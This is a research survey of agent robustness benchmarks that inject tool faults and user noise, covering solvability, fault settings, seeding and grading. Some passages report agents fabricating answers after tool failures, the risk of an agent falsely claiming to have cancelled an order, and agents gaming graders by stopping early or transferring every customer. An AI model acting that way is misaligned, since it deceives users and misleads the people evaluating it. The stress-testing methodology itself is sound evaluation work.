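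The researchers linked every perturbation to a published study or a GitHub bug report, and they checked each cited report by hand. In one report, a user's typo ended up in a tool's name and crashed the program that runs the tools. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and the agent software froze.

The bug reports show that these conditions occur, but not how often. The benchmark also doesn't always reproduce the reported failure. One report describes an agent that hung indefinitely because its software had no time limit for slow tools. In the benchmark's version, the agent promptly receives the message "Tool execution timed out" and can respond to it. The original fault was in the software around the language model, so a better model would not have prevented it.

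The 22 perturbations fall into four groups, named after parts of the Markov decision process. The last column gives the average loss across the 21 models, in percentage points.

| Group | Number | What changes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | The request has typos or new wording, or the descriptions of tools and parameters have new wording | 3 |
| Action | 6 | The agent's list gains a wrong tool, in five cases with the same name as the right one | 15 |
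| Reward | 6 | Tool descriptions advertise costs or response times, and the names of tools can point to the wrong choice | 41 |
| Transition | 6 | The first call returns an error, such as a time-out, a refused login or a notice that a parameter is no longer valid | 29 |

Only the transition group needs an interception layer. Two of the observation perturbations are user noise, and the remaining 14 perturbations change the list of tools before the agent starts. The label "reward" is slightly confusing because the grader's rule stays the same. It refers to information that should help the agent choose between similar tools. The most common error in the reward group was picking a tool whose name suggested efficiency, although its description listed a higher cost.

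Zhou and colleagues write that reward and transition perturbations reduce accuracy by roughly 40% and 30%, but these figures are percentage points. The models averaged about 66% accuracy in the clean condition, so the relative drops are about 62% and 44%.

The reward and action losses are less certain than they look in the table. One of the five source benchmarks, ToolEyes, doesn't support these two groups, and judging by the sample counts, it supplies about 70 of the 199 tasks. The clean score includes these tasks, but the perturbed scores leave them out. If the ToolEyes tasks are easier than the rest, the losses are overstated. The difference in task sets could also help explain why one model, MUA-RL-32B, appeared to do slightly better with an extra wrong tool on its list. The transition losses don't have this problem, because they cover all 199 tasks.

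They have a different one, the definition of recovery. After the error, the agent gets full credit if it makes the correct call on its next turn, and none if it gives up or makes a wrong call. This is reasonable for a time-out. But when a login is refused, repeating the call would rarely help, and telling the user may be the best response. The notice about an invalid parameter is even more awkward. If the expected call stays the same, an agent that follows the notice and removes the parameter gets no credit, while one that ignores it gets full credit.

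The models' errors suggest that this could matter. A three-billion-parameter model trained for tool use failed 808 of its transition tests. In 47% of these failures it made no second call, and often told the user that the tool had failed and that they should try again later. In the other 53% it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different arguments. Some of these responses would have been sensible in a real system.

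Larger models were not clearly more robust. Under transition errors, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 29 points and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 38. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the gap doesn't establish that the larger model is more fragile, but there is no evidence that size helps. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model tested, lost 28 points under transition errors and 33 under reward perturbations. All the other models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

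## Keeping a perturbed task solvable

A failure under noise counts against an agent only if the agent could have succeeded. If noise removes every way to reach an accepted outcome, careful and careless agents both fail, and the result doesn't show how well either handles noise.

Even a few unsolvable tasks distort the scores. Suppose an agent solves 70% of the clean tasks and noise never makes it fail a task that is still solvable. If the noise makes a random 15% of the tasks unsolvable, its success rate still falls to 59.5%. An equally robust agent that starts at 40% falls to 34%. Both look fragile, and the stronger one seems to lose more, 10.5 points against 6. Unsolvable tasks also exaggerate real losses. If a benchmark reports a relative drop of 20% and a tenth of its tasks are unsolvable, the drop on the other tasks is only about 11%.

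### Four conditions

Papers on noise benchmarks often promise solvability without fully defining it. The four conditions below are a synthesis of what several of them require.

- **Same goal and grader.** The user still wants the same thing, and the grader still accepts the same outcomes.
- **Obtainable facts.** The agent can still get every fact it needs from a tool, the user or the policy, and can tell a true value from a false one.
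- **A working route.** Some permitted action still makes each required change or delivers the required answer.
- **Enough steps.** The agent can recover from the noise and finish the task within the step limit.

A run has to meet all four conditions at once, because two perturbations that are harmless separately can together leave the agent without a fact it needs. For example, if the record omits the cabin class, the agent can still ask the traveller, unless she has forgotten it too.

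The second condition is hardest to judge when a failure is silent. If a lookup returns a price that is 15% too high, a second lookup might expose the mistake, so the agent can still succeed. But it has no reason to repeat this lookup rather than any other, and if it repeats all of them, it may run out of steps. Such a task is technically solvable, but failing it is weak evidence that the agent was careless.

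### The baggage question under ten kinds of noise

Under the policy in *τ-bench*, the baggage allowance for reservation WUNA5K depends on the traveller's cabin class and membership tier. The same is true in *τ²-Bench* if it kept this rule along with the airline domain. The truncated record in *AgentNoiseBench* omits the cabin class, so an agent can't determine the allowance from that record alone.

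The table applies the four conditions to the examples that Wang and colleagues published for their ten noise types.

| Noise | Effect on the needed facts | When the task stays solvable |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | None lost, since the clean request has no reservation number either | If the simulated traveller answers when the agent asks about her booking |
| Inconsistent request | None lost, since the traveller is only guessing | Always |
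| Redundant request | None lost | Always |
| Topic drift | None lost | If the grader ignores the added questions about meals and seats |
| Boundary probing | None lost | If the traveller doesn't go on to buy an extra bag, which would change the database |
| Execution failure | The whole record is missing | If a retry works or another source gives the cabin |
| Incomplete record | The cabin is missing | If a second lookup returns it or the traveller knows it |
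| Erroneous record | The cabin is false | If another source gives the true cabin and the agent can tell which one to trust |
| Misleading record | The cabin is missing, and a note suggests that extra bags are often free | If the agent can get the cabin elsewhere and the policy overrides the note |
| Redundant record | None lost | Always |

User noise does little damage here because the rewritten requests don't hide any fact that appeared only in the original request. Tool noise is more dangerous, and its effect depends on how long it lasts. A single "service unavailable" error is harmless if the next lookup works. If the error persists, the agent has to rely on the simulated traveller, which may not have the cabin information and might say so or make something up.

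The false record, with first class and three bags, is the hardest case. If a second lookup returned the true record, the agent would have two conflicting records and no rule for choosing between them, so it would need a third lookup or confirmation from the traveller. If the noise generator rewrites each reply separately, the second lookup might return a different false cabin, and the agent would know something is wrong without knowing the correct cabin. If the generator returns the same false record every time, only a source outside the reservation system can reveal the mistake.

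### How AgentNoiseBench states the requirement

Wang and colleagues make solvability a constraint on the search for a noise-writing prompt:

θ\* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1

Here *x* is one input to the agent, either a user message or a tool result. The language model *G* rewrites *x* according to the prompt θ. *L* measures how much the rewritten input harms a reference agent *A*. *S* equals 1 if the input "remains solvable", and the search may use only prompts for which *S* = 1.

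The February 2026 preprint doesn't explain how to compute *S*. A language model, a person or a program that runs the task could determine it, and these would give very different guarantees. The ICML 2026 abstract repeats the claim that the pipeline preserves solvability but doesn't describe a check either.

The formula has two further weaknesses. It applies to one input at a time, whereas solvability depends on the whole run, including the other tools, the user's knowledge and the remaining steps. It also constrains only the search for the prompt. Once Wang and colleagues have fixed the prompt, the generator writes new noise for every agent, which the formula does not test. A prompt that produced solvable noise during the search could therefore produce an unsolvable record later.

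### Faults that clear on a retry

One safeguard is to make the fault temporary. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each noisy run has one of four faults: a time-out, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value. The fault occurs once and later calls work normally, so the paper describes recovery as "available by construction".

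This description fits a time-out better than a missing tool. The injection layer removes a tool used in the task's known solution, and the paper later calls this "the one fault no retry can undo". If the tool stays missing, the task may no longer have a solution. If the tool comes back after one failed call, an agent that stops trying because of the error message will fail for an understandable reason.

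The ambiguity matters because a missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as that model's clean run. This happened in 39.9% of runs with a missing tool and about 60% of runs with each of the other faults. Two clean runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, so most of the faults made little measurable difference.

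Kraishan also automatically tested the injection layer before collecting data. The test confirmed that clean runs had no injected faults, that each fault occurred exactly once, and that a corrupted value left the database unchanged. Such a test catches programming errors, but a correctly injected fault can still make a task unsolvable.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) lets some faults clear by chance. Its testbed, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. After a time-out, a network error or a locked database, each retry has a 50% chance of success, so three retries all fail in one case out of eight. The agent can keep trying within its 20 steps, which makes the task nearly always solvable, but a sensible decision to stop after three retries can count as a failure.

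Recovery also uses up steps. Kraishan stopped every run after 15 tool calls, and 23.2% of the clean runs reached that limit. Renaming a parameter added 1.85 steps on average and raised that share to 31.7%. Some of these agents might have recovered with a few more calls. A benchmark can reduce this problem by setting a limit well above what clean runs need and using it for both clean and perturbed runs.

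### Another tool for the same job

When a fault persists, a task stays solvable only if the agent has another way to complete it. Kaynar and colleagues designed an alternative route for every task, such as another file with the same data or another tool that can access the data. When a tool persistently returned a "not found" error, 58.6% of runs ended with the correct answer, compared with only 6.6% when the operating system denied permission to read a file.

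The difference probably comes from what each fault blocks. The "not found" error comes from the injection layer and affects calls to one tool, so an agent may be able to open the same file with another tool. The permission error comes from the operating system, which refuses every tool that tries to read the file, so switching tools doesn't help.

Kaynar and colleagues also repeated the 24 tasks with permission errors while allowing agents to change the file's permissions. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4 could evidently do the work once it had access to the file. Its earlier failures may mean that the designed routes were very hard to find or that some of them didn't work under this fault. The paper doesn't report a test in which somebody followed each route with the fault in place, so it is unclear how many of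 the failures under permission errors were avoidable.

### Bench2Robust

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, control solvability more directly than the other benchmarks. (This is a different team from the one that wrote *Learning to Act under Noise*.) They assign each run to one of three scenarios:

- **Retry.** Every tool can still work, and the faults are temporary.
- **Switch.** One tool stays blocked for the whole run, but another provides equivalent information.
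- **No route.** Every tool that could solve the task stays blocked, so the agent should stop and pass the user to a human.

Random faults can also affect any tool that the scenario doesn't block. The nine kinds of fault include time-outs, refused logins, missing fields and numbers that are wrong by 10–25%.

#### The added tools

The shop tasks come with 16 tools. To create more alternatives, the researchers added five:

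| Added tool | What it can replace | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| `search_product_by_name` | `get_product_details` | Uses a product's name instead of its ID |
| `get_item_by_product_options` | `get_item_details` | Finds an item by its options instead of its ID |
| `get_orders_for_user` | `get_order_details` | Returns a summary of all the user's orders |
| `get_user_by_order` | The tools that find a user by email or by name and postcode | Starts from an order number |
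| `check_order_item_availability` | A product lookup followed by manual comparison | Checks in one call whether an exchange is possible |

These tools are only roughly equivalent. For example, the summary of a user's orders can lack details the agent needs, so the agent may have to combine several tools. All five also only read data, so none could replace the tool that cancels an order if it were permanently blocked. The added tools therefore test how agents find another route to information, but not to an action.

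The switch scenario also doesn't always require the agent to switch tools. The software picks a group of equivalent tools and blocks one of them at random. If the group has two tools, it blocks the added one about half the time, and an agent that prefers the standard tool may never notice. A stricter test would block the tool that the agent tries first.

#### The caps on random faults

Each call to an unblocked tool has a 60% chance of being fault-free. The chance of ten fault-free calls in a row is 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Without any limits, ten calls would have four faults on average, and three attempts at the same call would all fail 6.4% of the time.

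A run can have at most five random faults, and the same tool can fail at most twice in a row. If an agent repeats every call that visibly fails, each call will therefore succeed by the third consecutive attempt, and the agent will waste at most five calls. These limits don't apply to tools that the scenario blocks, since those must stay unavailable however often the agent calls them.

The guarantee is much weaker for silent failures, because the agent has no error message to prompt a retry and a second lookup can return another false value. Each call has a 40% chance of a fault, including a 14% chance of a silent failure, so a run of ten calls has roughly a three-in-four chance of at least one silent failure.

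The retries are also unrealistically safe and effective. A visible failure always stops the call before it changes the database, so repeating the call cannot create a duplicate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real requests can fail after taking partial effect. The software also draws a new fault for each call, so even a refused login can clear when the agent tries again. The benchmark therefore rewards retrying a refused login, which would not help if the password were actually wrong.

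#### How much performance the agents lost

Success rates fell under faults in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten task groups, by between 1.8 and 46.7 percentage points. The table gives the results for four of the groups, in percent, with the clean score first and the score under faults second. These runs used only the standard tools.

| Model | *τ²-Bench* shop | *τ²-Bench* airline | *τ²-Bench* phone support | BFCL |
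|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1 → 15.8 | 62.0 → 52.0 | 21.1 → 19.3 | 31.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 → 17.5 | 32.0 → 38.0 | 25.4 → 21.1 | 26.0 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0 → 21.1 | 30.0 → 22.0 | 21.1 → 16.7 | 39.5 → 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.9 → 42.1 | 46.0 → 40.0 | 36.8 → 25.4 | 59.5 → 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0 → 37.7 | 50.0 → 36.0 | 38.6 → 29.8 | 50.0 → 29.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5 → 29.8 | 64.0 → 52.0 | 89.5 → 68.4 | 77.5 → 38.5 |
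| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9 → 56.1 | 68.0 → 52.0 | 91.2 → 71.1 | 81.5 → 54.5 |

The one apparent improvement, for Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, could be due to chance because there are only 50 such tasks. Qwen3-4B lost little on phone support, but it solved few of those tasks to begin with, so the small loss isn't a sign of robustness.

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve recovery in two ways. One was to add notes, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory, to the prompt. The notes contain estimates of how often runs recovered from each error, lists of alternative tools, and rules such as retrying at least once before doing anything else. The other was to train the model on runs with faults. The next table shows the success rates on 402 shop tasks held out of training.

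| Model | Clean | Faults, standard tools | Faults, added tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B with notes | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, with notes | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.3 | 33.3 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with notes | 57.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.8 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, with notes | 59.4 | 41.4 | 44.6 |

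These gains are evidence of solvability. The notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 20.1% to 36.9%, and since they can't repair a blocked tool, many of the earlier failures must have been avoidable. The researchers updated the estimates after each test task according to whether the agent had passed, feedback that a deployed agent would usually lack. But on the full set of 1,339 shop tasks, fixed notes still raised the score from 23.2% to 37.8%, compared with 41.6% for the updated ones.

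The best score with faults, 45.5%, is about 18 points below the clean score. Unsolvable runs might explain some of the remaining failures, but most of the gap disappears when the noise is milder. When 95% of calls were clean, the trained model with notes scored 62.2% using the standard tools.

The effect of the added tools is less clear. They raised the untrained Qwen3-4B's success rate under faults by 11.8 points on the 402 tasks, but by only 3.2 points on the full set that includes them, which implies almost no gain on the other 937 tasks. Chance may explain part of this discrepancy, because the full-set scores don't include a measure of variation between runs. Extra tools could also make tasks easier when nothing fails, and Chen and colleagues don't report separate clean scores with and without them.

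Tighter caps on faults made almost no difference to the untrained model. It scored 23.9% with at most three faults and no two in a row on the same tool, and 21.9% with at most seven faults and up to three in a row. The trained model with notes benefited more, scoring 52.2% under the tight caps and 41.8% under the loose ones. Keeping a task solvable doesn't help an agent that stops at the first error, and the untrained model often gave up too early to benefit. It averaged 10.3 steps under faults and 11.9 in clean runs, although recovery should have required more steps.

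### When no route remains

One published run of Bench2Robust shows why an agent that stops is hard to score. A customer wants to change the address on an order, exchange an item in it and cancel a second order. The untrained model completes the first two jobs. When it looks up the second order, the tool reports that a required field is missing, and the model transfers the customer to a human.

An agent that gives up on the cancellation after the fault should have tried again if the fault was temporary, but it did the right thing if every route to the cancellation was blocked. The usual grader would fail the run either way, because the expected database still contains the cancellation.

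For this reason, Chen and colleagues trained on the no-route scenario but left it out of their measured results. They also didn't reward correct stopping during training, because they worried the model would learn to give up too soon. The share of runs in which the model passed the user to a human rose from 23.7% to 33.3% over training, but they don't treat this as evidence that it learned when to stop.

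A suitable grader would need a new expected outcome for each unsolvable task. In the example, it should accept a database with the new address and the exchange but without the cancellation. It would also have to check what the agent told the customer. Otherwise an agent could pass after falsely claiming to have cancelled the order.

Rewarding agents for stopping also gives them an easy way to score points. In the last phase of training, 25% of runs had no route. If a test had the same mix and gave full credit for stopping in those runs, an agent that transferred every customer immediately would score 25%, while the untrained Qwen3-4B solved 20.1% of its tasks under faults with the standard tools. A benchmark should therefore report separately how often agents stop when no route exists and how often they stop when one remains.

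Kaynar and colleagues' grading scheme could handle part of this problem. A language model compares each final answer with the true one and labels it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. An honest failure either reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result. Two language-model judges agreed on 94% of the runs they both labelled. Every task in RetryRealistic is supposed to have a working route, so an honest failure there is still a failure, though a safer one than fabrication. On a task with no working route, an explicit report of what went wrong could count as success, but an empty answer should not.

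### Testing solvability directly

The most direct way to check that a task is still solvable is to have a program run a known solution in the noisy environment, as Tian and colleagues did for ToolBench-X. If the program reaches the expected answer, at least one solution works under that fault.

A program used to check that a perturbed task is still solvable should take every argument from earlier replies instead of replaying recorded calls. Suppose a recorded solution looks up reservation WUNA5K and then cancels it. Replaying both calls will succeed even if the lookup returns a false record, because the program already has the reservation number and doesn't use the reply. This shows that the cancellation tool works, but not that an agent could have found out what to cancel. Even a program that takes its arguments from replies is written with knowledge of where the fault is, and it doesn't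 test whether a simulated user would answer the agent's questions.

Human reviewers can find problems that a program would overlook, such as a rewritten request that changes the user's goal. They can also judge whether an agent has any reason to doubt a false value. But they read the task without running it, so they can easily miss an interaction between several tools or a step limit that is too tight. A language model is cheaper and can examine every perturbation, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the noise. Neither can review noise in advance if the generator writes it during the run.

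Test results offer another check on solvability, because any success proves that the task was solvable in that run. If 24 models each attempt a noisy task four times, and each attempt independently has at least a 5% chance of success, the probability that all 96 attempts fail is under 1%. A task that every model solves in clean runs but none solves under noise is therefore worth inspecting manually.

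The averages that Wang and colleagues publish for individual noise types give some indication of whether perturbed tasks remain solvable. On *VitaBench*'s in-store tasks, o3 scored 62% with incomplete tool results, almost as high as its clean score of 64%. An average of 62% is possible only if at least 62% of the tasks are solvable in some runs. GPT-4.1 fell from 59% to 13% under the same type of noise, but this drop doesn't by itself show that the noise removed essential facts.

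The food-delivery results don't show whether the tasks stayed solvable. Execution failures reduced the success rates of all 16 models in that comparison from between 40% and 62% to between 14% and 29%. Every model may handle the failures badly, or many of the failures may have left no way to complete the task. Results for individual tasks would help separate these explanations.

This kind of inspection can wrongly flag a task that is solvable but very hard, and it can miss a task that the noise makes unsolvable only for agents that take a particular path. If researchers select tasks because agents passed them in clean runs, some of those passes were lucky, and the agents would do worse on a second run even without noise. Researchers should therefore repeat the clean runs after selecting the tasks, and compare the noisy results with the new clean ones.

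### Defects that come from the original benchmark

A task can also be unsolvable before anyone adds noise, for example because the expected database is wrong or the user simulator leaves out a necessary detail. The most serious simulator errors that Barres and colleagues found in clean airline conversations made the task unsolvable.

Tasks that always fail, with or without noise, make the absolute loss from noise look smaller. If noise lowers an agent's score from 80% to 60% on solvable tasks, and a tenth of the benchmark's tasks always fail, the measured scores are 72% and 54%. The measured loss is then 18 percentage points instead of 20, while the relative drop stays at 25%.

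The opposite defect, a task that an agent can pass without doing any work, distorts both measures. Suppose a customer asks for a change that the policy forbids. The database should then stay unchanged, so a grader that only compares databases will pass an agent that gives up after the first error. If a tenth of the tasks are like this, the same agent's measured scores are 82% and 64%, and its relative drop is only 22%.

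Qwen3-4B lost 40 points on the shop tasks in *τ²-Bench* but only 10 on the airline tasks, possibly in part because it often gave up early, which would not lower its score on airline tasks where the right response is to refuse. It lost between 29 and 32 points on Airline-3I, a larger set of tasks that extends the same domain. However, the original airline set is small, and nobody has counted how many of the model's passes came from doing nothing.

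Running an agent that never calls a tool would give a direct estimate of how many tasks have this defect. Kraishan guarded against some other defects by requiring that each task's services run locally and that its known solution be executable. These requirements and a limit on the number of user turns left 312 of 400 candidate tasks. An executable solution doesn't guarantee that the grader accepts every valid outcome. Two clean runs may end in different states because the agent made a mistake in one or because the task has more than one good answer. If a benchmark accepts only one of those answers, it can record a failure under noise even though the agent recovered and served the user well.

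## Setting the strength and timing of noise

Two benchmarks that inject "tool failures" can test very different things. An agent looking up reservation WUNA5K might get a time-out on one call in ten in one benchmark, and a false record on every call in the other. Experimenters must choose how much noise to add and when to add it, and a measured drop in performance means little unless readers know those choices.

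### Five settings

| Setting | What it controls | A mild and a harsh version for WUNA5K |
|---|---|---|
| Share | How many calls or user messages are noisy | One lookup in ten fails, or one in two |
| Severity | How far a noisy message or result departs from the clean one | The record lacks one field, or all but one |
| Persistence | How long a fault lasts | The next lookup works, or every later lookup fails |
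| Position | When in the run the noise occurs | During an optional check, or just before the agent changes the booking |
| Combination | How many kinds of noise occur in one run | A truncated record, or a truncated record and a vague traveller |

The effect of a noise setting depends on the length of the task. If each call has a 20% chance of a fault, a task with two calls has at least one fault 36% of the time, and a task with ten calls 89% of the time. Long tasks then look fragile partly because they contain more noise. Injecting exactly one fault per run avoids this, but gives long tasks a lower fault rate per call.

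A fault type can also occur much less often than its configured weight would suggest. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a fault-injection layer for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. The layer can inject persistent faults, transient faults and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. Intermittent faults had 8.0% of the weight in the mix but made up only 6 of the 1,905 faults that occurred. Once selected, an intermittent fault has less than a 10% chance of occurring on each call, while a persistent fault recurs on every matching call. By logging every fault, the researchers found that the experiment had tested almost only persistent faults.

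More noise doesn't always cause proportionally more harm. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) split 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and inserted misleading or altered information. Going from one insertion to three raised the average loss from 45 to 72 percentage points for insertions that suggested an unsuitable method, but only from 88 to 90 points for those that confused correlation with causation, because a single insertion had already ruined most runs.

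### ReliabilityBench

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined three settings in one measure, the "reliability surface":

R(k, ε, λ) = the average, over all tasks, of the probability that *k* runs of the task all succeed

- *k* is the number of repetitions.
- ε is the strength of the changes to the request. At 0.1, the request has synonyms, different date formats or a different order of constraints. At 0.2, it can also contain paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections.
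- λ is the level of tool faults. The levels 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to faults on 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5% of calls.

For example, R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the chance that an agent solves a task twice in a row when the request is heavily reworded and about one in six tool calls is faulty.

The scales for ε and λ are less regular than they look. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the fault rate but also changes the types of fault. The faults at 0.1 are time-outs, slow replies and empty replies, while those at 0.2 are time-outs, rate limits, partial or outdated data and changed formats. A larger performance loss at 0.2 could therefore come from the higher rate or from the new types of fault.

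Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step where the model criticises its own failures. In both designs, each model attempted 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with three values of ε, two of λ (0 and 0.2) and two runs per combination, for 480 runs, or "episodes", per model. Another 320 runs tested types of fault separately, bringing the total to 1,280.

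Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% (141 of 160), and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%. The 160 runs cover only 20 tasks, with eight runs each, so if two tasks went from always solved to never solved, the loss would be 16 runs, more than Gemini's 14. The result is good evidence that rewording hurt these agents on some of these tasks, but the loss could easily differ on other tasks.

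The evidence about types of fault is much weaker. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with time-outs, 78 with partial responses, 77 with mixed faults and 75 with rate limits, which are errors that require the caller to wait because it has sent too many requests. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, and reports that agents tended to abandon the task instead of retrying. The conclusion is plausible, but a difference of two to four runs could be due to chance. The reported finding that ReAct is more robust than Reflexion could also be due to chance. With Gemini and the strongest rewording, ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 69.

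The experiment tested only two models, both from 2024, so it doesn't show whether stronger models cope better or whether the same faults are hardest for other models. The tasks were also easy for these two models, which each solved at least 95% of them when the tasks weren't reworded. Two values of λ are too few to locate a fault rate at which performance collapses, although finding such thresholds is one of the stated uses of the surface.

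### Why clean and noisy runs need the same tasks

Differences in task difficulty can hide an effect of noise or be mistaken for one. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. Experimenters draw 50 tasks at random for each condition and run each task four times. Even if the noise has no effect, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If they use the same 50 tasks in both conditions, the standard deviation falls to about four points, because a hard task lowers both scores equally.

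Each noisy score also has to be compared with the right clean score. Wang and colleagues' *AgentNoiseBench* has separate tables for user noise and tool noise, and the clean scores on food-delivery tasks often differ between the two. o3's clean score is 39.0% in the user-noise table and 53.7% in the tool-noise table. When users contradicted themselves, o3 scored 47.0%, which is 8 points above the first clean score and almost 7 below the second.

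Lyu and colleagues compared clean and perturbed versions of each task by running each version three times under the same settings. They started every run from scratch instead of editing the transcript of a clean run, because an agent may take different steps after it receives wrong information.

Pairing clean runs with faulty ones also helps separate a model's sensitivity to faults from its general weakness. Iannillo and colleagues ran two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks and counted how many runs finished without a crash or time-out. The larger model finished fewer runs than the smaller one both with faults (91.1% against 95.6%) and without them (96.9% against 99.1%). About half of the gap with faults was therefore already present in the clean runs, and the other half is small enough to be chance, so the results don't establish that the larger model handles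 faults worse. The clean runs used the same injection layer with its faults switched off, so any delay from the layer itself affected both conditions.

### What a seed holds constant

A random seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Many benchmarks fix the seed so that every agent gets the same faults, but this works only while the agents make the same calls.

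If the seed determines which call number gets a fault, two agents with the same seed can face tests of different difficulty. Suppose the task is a baggage question and the fault falls on the third call. One agent looks up the reservation, the traveller's profile and then the flight status, so it loses the flight status, which it doesn't need. Another looks up the profile and the flight status first, so it loses the reservation record and has a harder test.

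Iannillo and colleagues' layer draws faults this way, so the faults depend on both the seed and the agent's earlier calls. Experimenters can do better by tying each draw to the task, the tool and the number of times the agent has used that tool, much as ToolBench-X does, so that the first reservation lookup in a given task fails for every agent or for none.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a random seed for fault injection that depends on the task, the trial, the step, the recovery attempt, the fault rate and the method under test. The paper uses the same set of seeds for all methods to match their faults. But if the method is part of the seed, each method gets its own draws, and the faults match only on average. Including the fault rate causes a similar problem, because raising the rate produces a new set of faults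 instead of adding to the old one. A simple remedy is to give each possible call a fixed random number between 0 and 1 and inject a fault whenever the number is below the chosen rate. Every fault at a rate of 10% then also occurs at 20%.

Seeding the injection layer can't equalise how many faults agents meet, because the agents decide how many calls to make. Iannillo and colleagues tested three agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. A planning loop from MCP-Bench met 8.6 faults per run, LangChain 2.3 and OpenAI's Agents SDK 1.8. LangChain's scores fell least, and it might have done better than the planning loop because it handled errors better or only because it met fewer faults. The number of faults can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's framework met the fewest and still seemed to lose more than LangChain.

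No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with the fault profile switched on, and in 17 of those 55 the agent never called a tool. Faults lowered the average quality score by 60% across all runs and by 67% when those 55 are excluded. The 67% figure describes the effect when an agent meets a fault, but excluding runs because of what the agent did can bias a comparison between agents. It is safer to report both figures, along with the number of faults per run.

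Agents that receive the same fault may not face the same test. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls can reveal the true value before the error has done harm, after it has done harm, or never. Suppose two agents receive a false record that puts the traveller in first class. One later opens a receipt that shows an economy fare, while the other never sees contrary evidence. If both give the wrong allowance, only the first has ignored evidence of the error.

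### How AgentNoiseBench tunes its noise

Wang and colleagues don't set a fault rate or a severity level. They search for a prompt that makes a language model write damaging noise. The search follows the formula already given for the solvability requirement:

θ\* = arg max over θ of L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1

As before, the generator *G* rewrites an input *x* according to the prompt θ, *L* measures the harm to the reference agent *A* (o3 in the paper's example), and *S* is 1 if the task stays solvable. The search selects θ\*, the prompt that does the most harm while keeping the task solvable. The generator's weights stay frozen.

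The search starts with a prompt, has the generator write noise, and measures how much the reference agent's performance drops. It then revises the prompt to increase that drop, subject to the solvability condition, and repeats. When the search ends, Wang and colleagues freeze the prompt and use it for every agent they test.

The formula contains only one input, but the same prompt has to work for many, so *L* is presumably an average. The description of the search omits how many rounds it took, who or what revised the prompt, and whether the search used the same tasks as the final test. It also gives no figure for how much more damage the final prompt did than the first, so it is unclear how much the tuning contributed.

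#### Whether the noise transfers fairly

Wang and colleagues argue that noise which disrupts a very capable agent will usually challenge others too, and that using one prompt for all agents makes the comparison fair. Almost every model did worse under noise. But untuned noise might have lowered performance just as much, so the drop doesn't show that the tuning transferred to other models.

If the noise exploited weaknesses specific to o3, its performance should drop more than other models'. On *τ²-Bench*, its relative drop under tool noise was 19%, the smallest of any model, and user noise lowered its success rate only from 0.70 to 0.68. On the question-answering tasks, however, its score fell from 0.46 to 0.35, a relative drop of 24%, compared with an average of about 17% for all models.

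These results suggest that the search didn't make the test especially unfair to o3, but there are several possible explanations. Perhaps o3 is unusually robust and would have lost even less under noise tuned on another model, or perhaps the search barely made the noise more harmful. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could repeat the search with several reference agents, test every agent on every version, and include the untuned prompt as a control. If each agent did worst on the noise tuned against it, the ranking would depend on the choice of reference agent.

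Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem by not tuning their perturbations against any agent. They also write and check all perturbations before the test, so every model gets the same ones.

#### Whether damaging noise is ordinary noise

The search in *AgentNoiseBench* favours the most harmful noise, though each piece may look realistic. Suppose ten prompts all produce plausible tool errors and cause losses between 5 and 30 points, with an average of 15. The search would pick the prompt that causes 30. That result is useful as a stress test but is a poor estimate of the loss in everyday use. The solvability condition lowers the measured loss by excluding real failures that leave the agent no way to finish the task, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

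Iannillo and colleagues tried to match their faults to real ones. They collected bug reports and code discussions from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 of them. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117, with high reported agreement. Of the failures that could go into the fault mix, 91.3% were persistent. Visible errors made up 71.2%, wrong or malformed results 19.1%, and delays or missing replies 9.7%.

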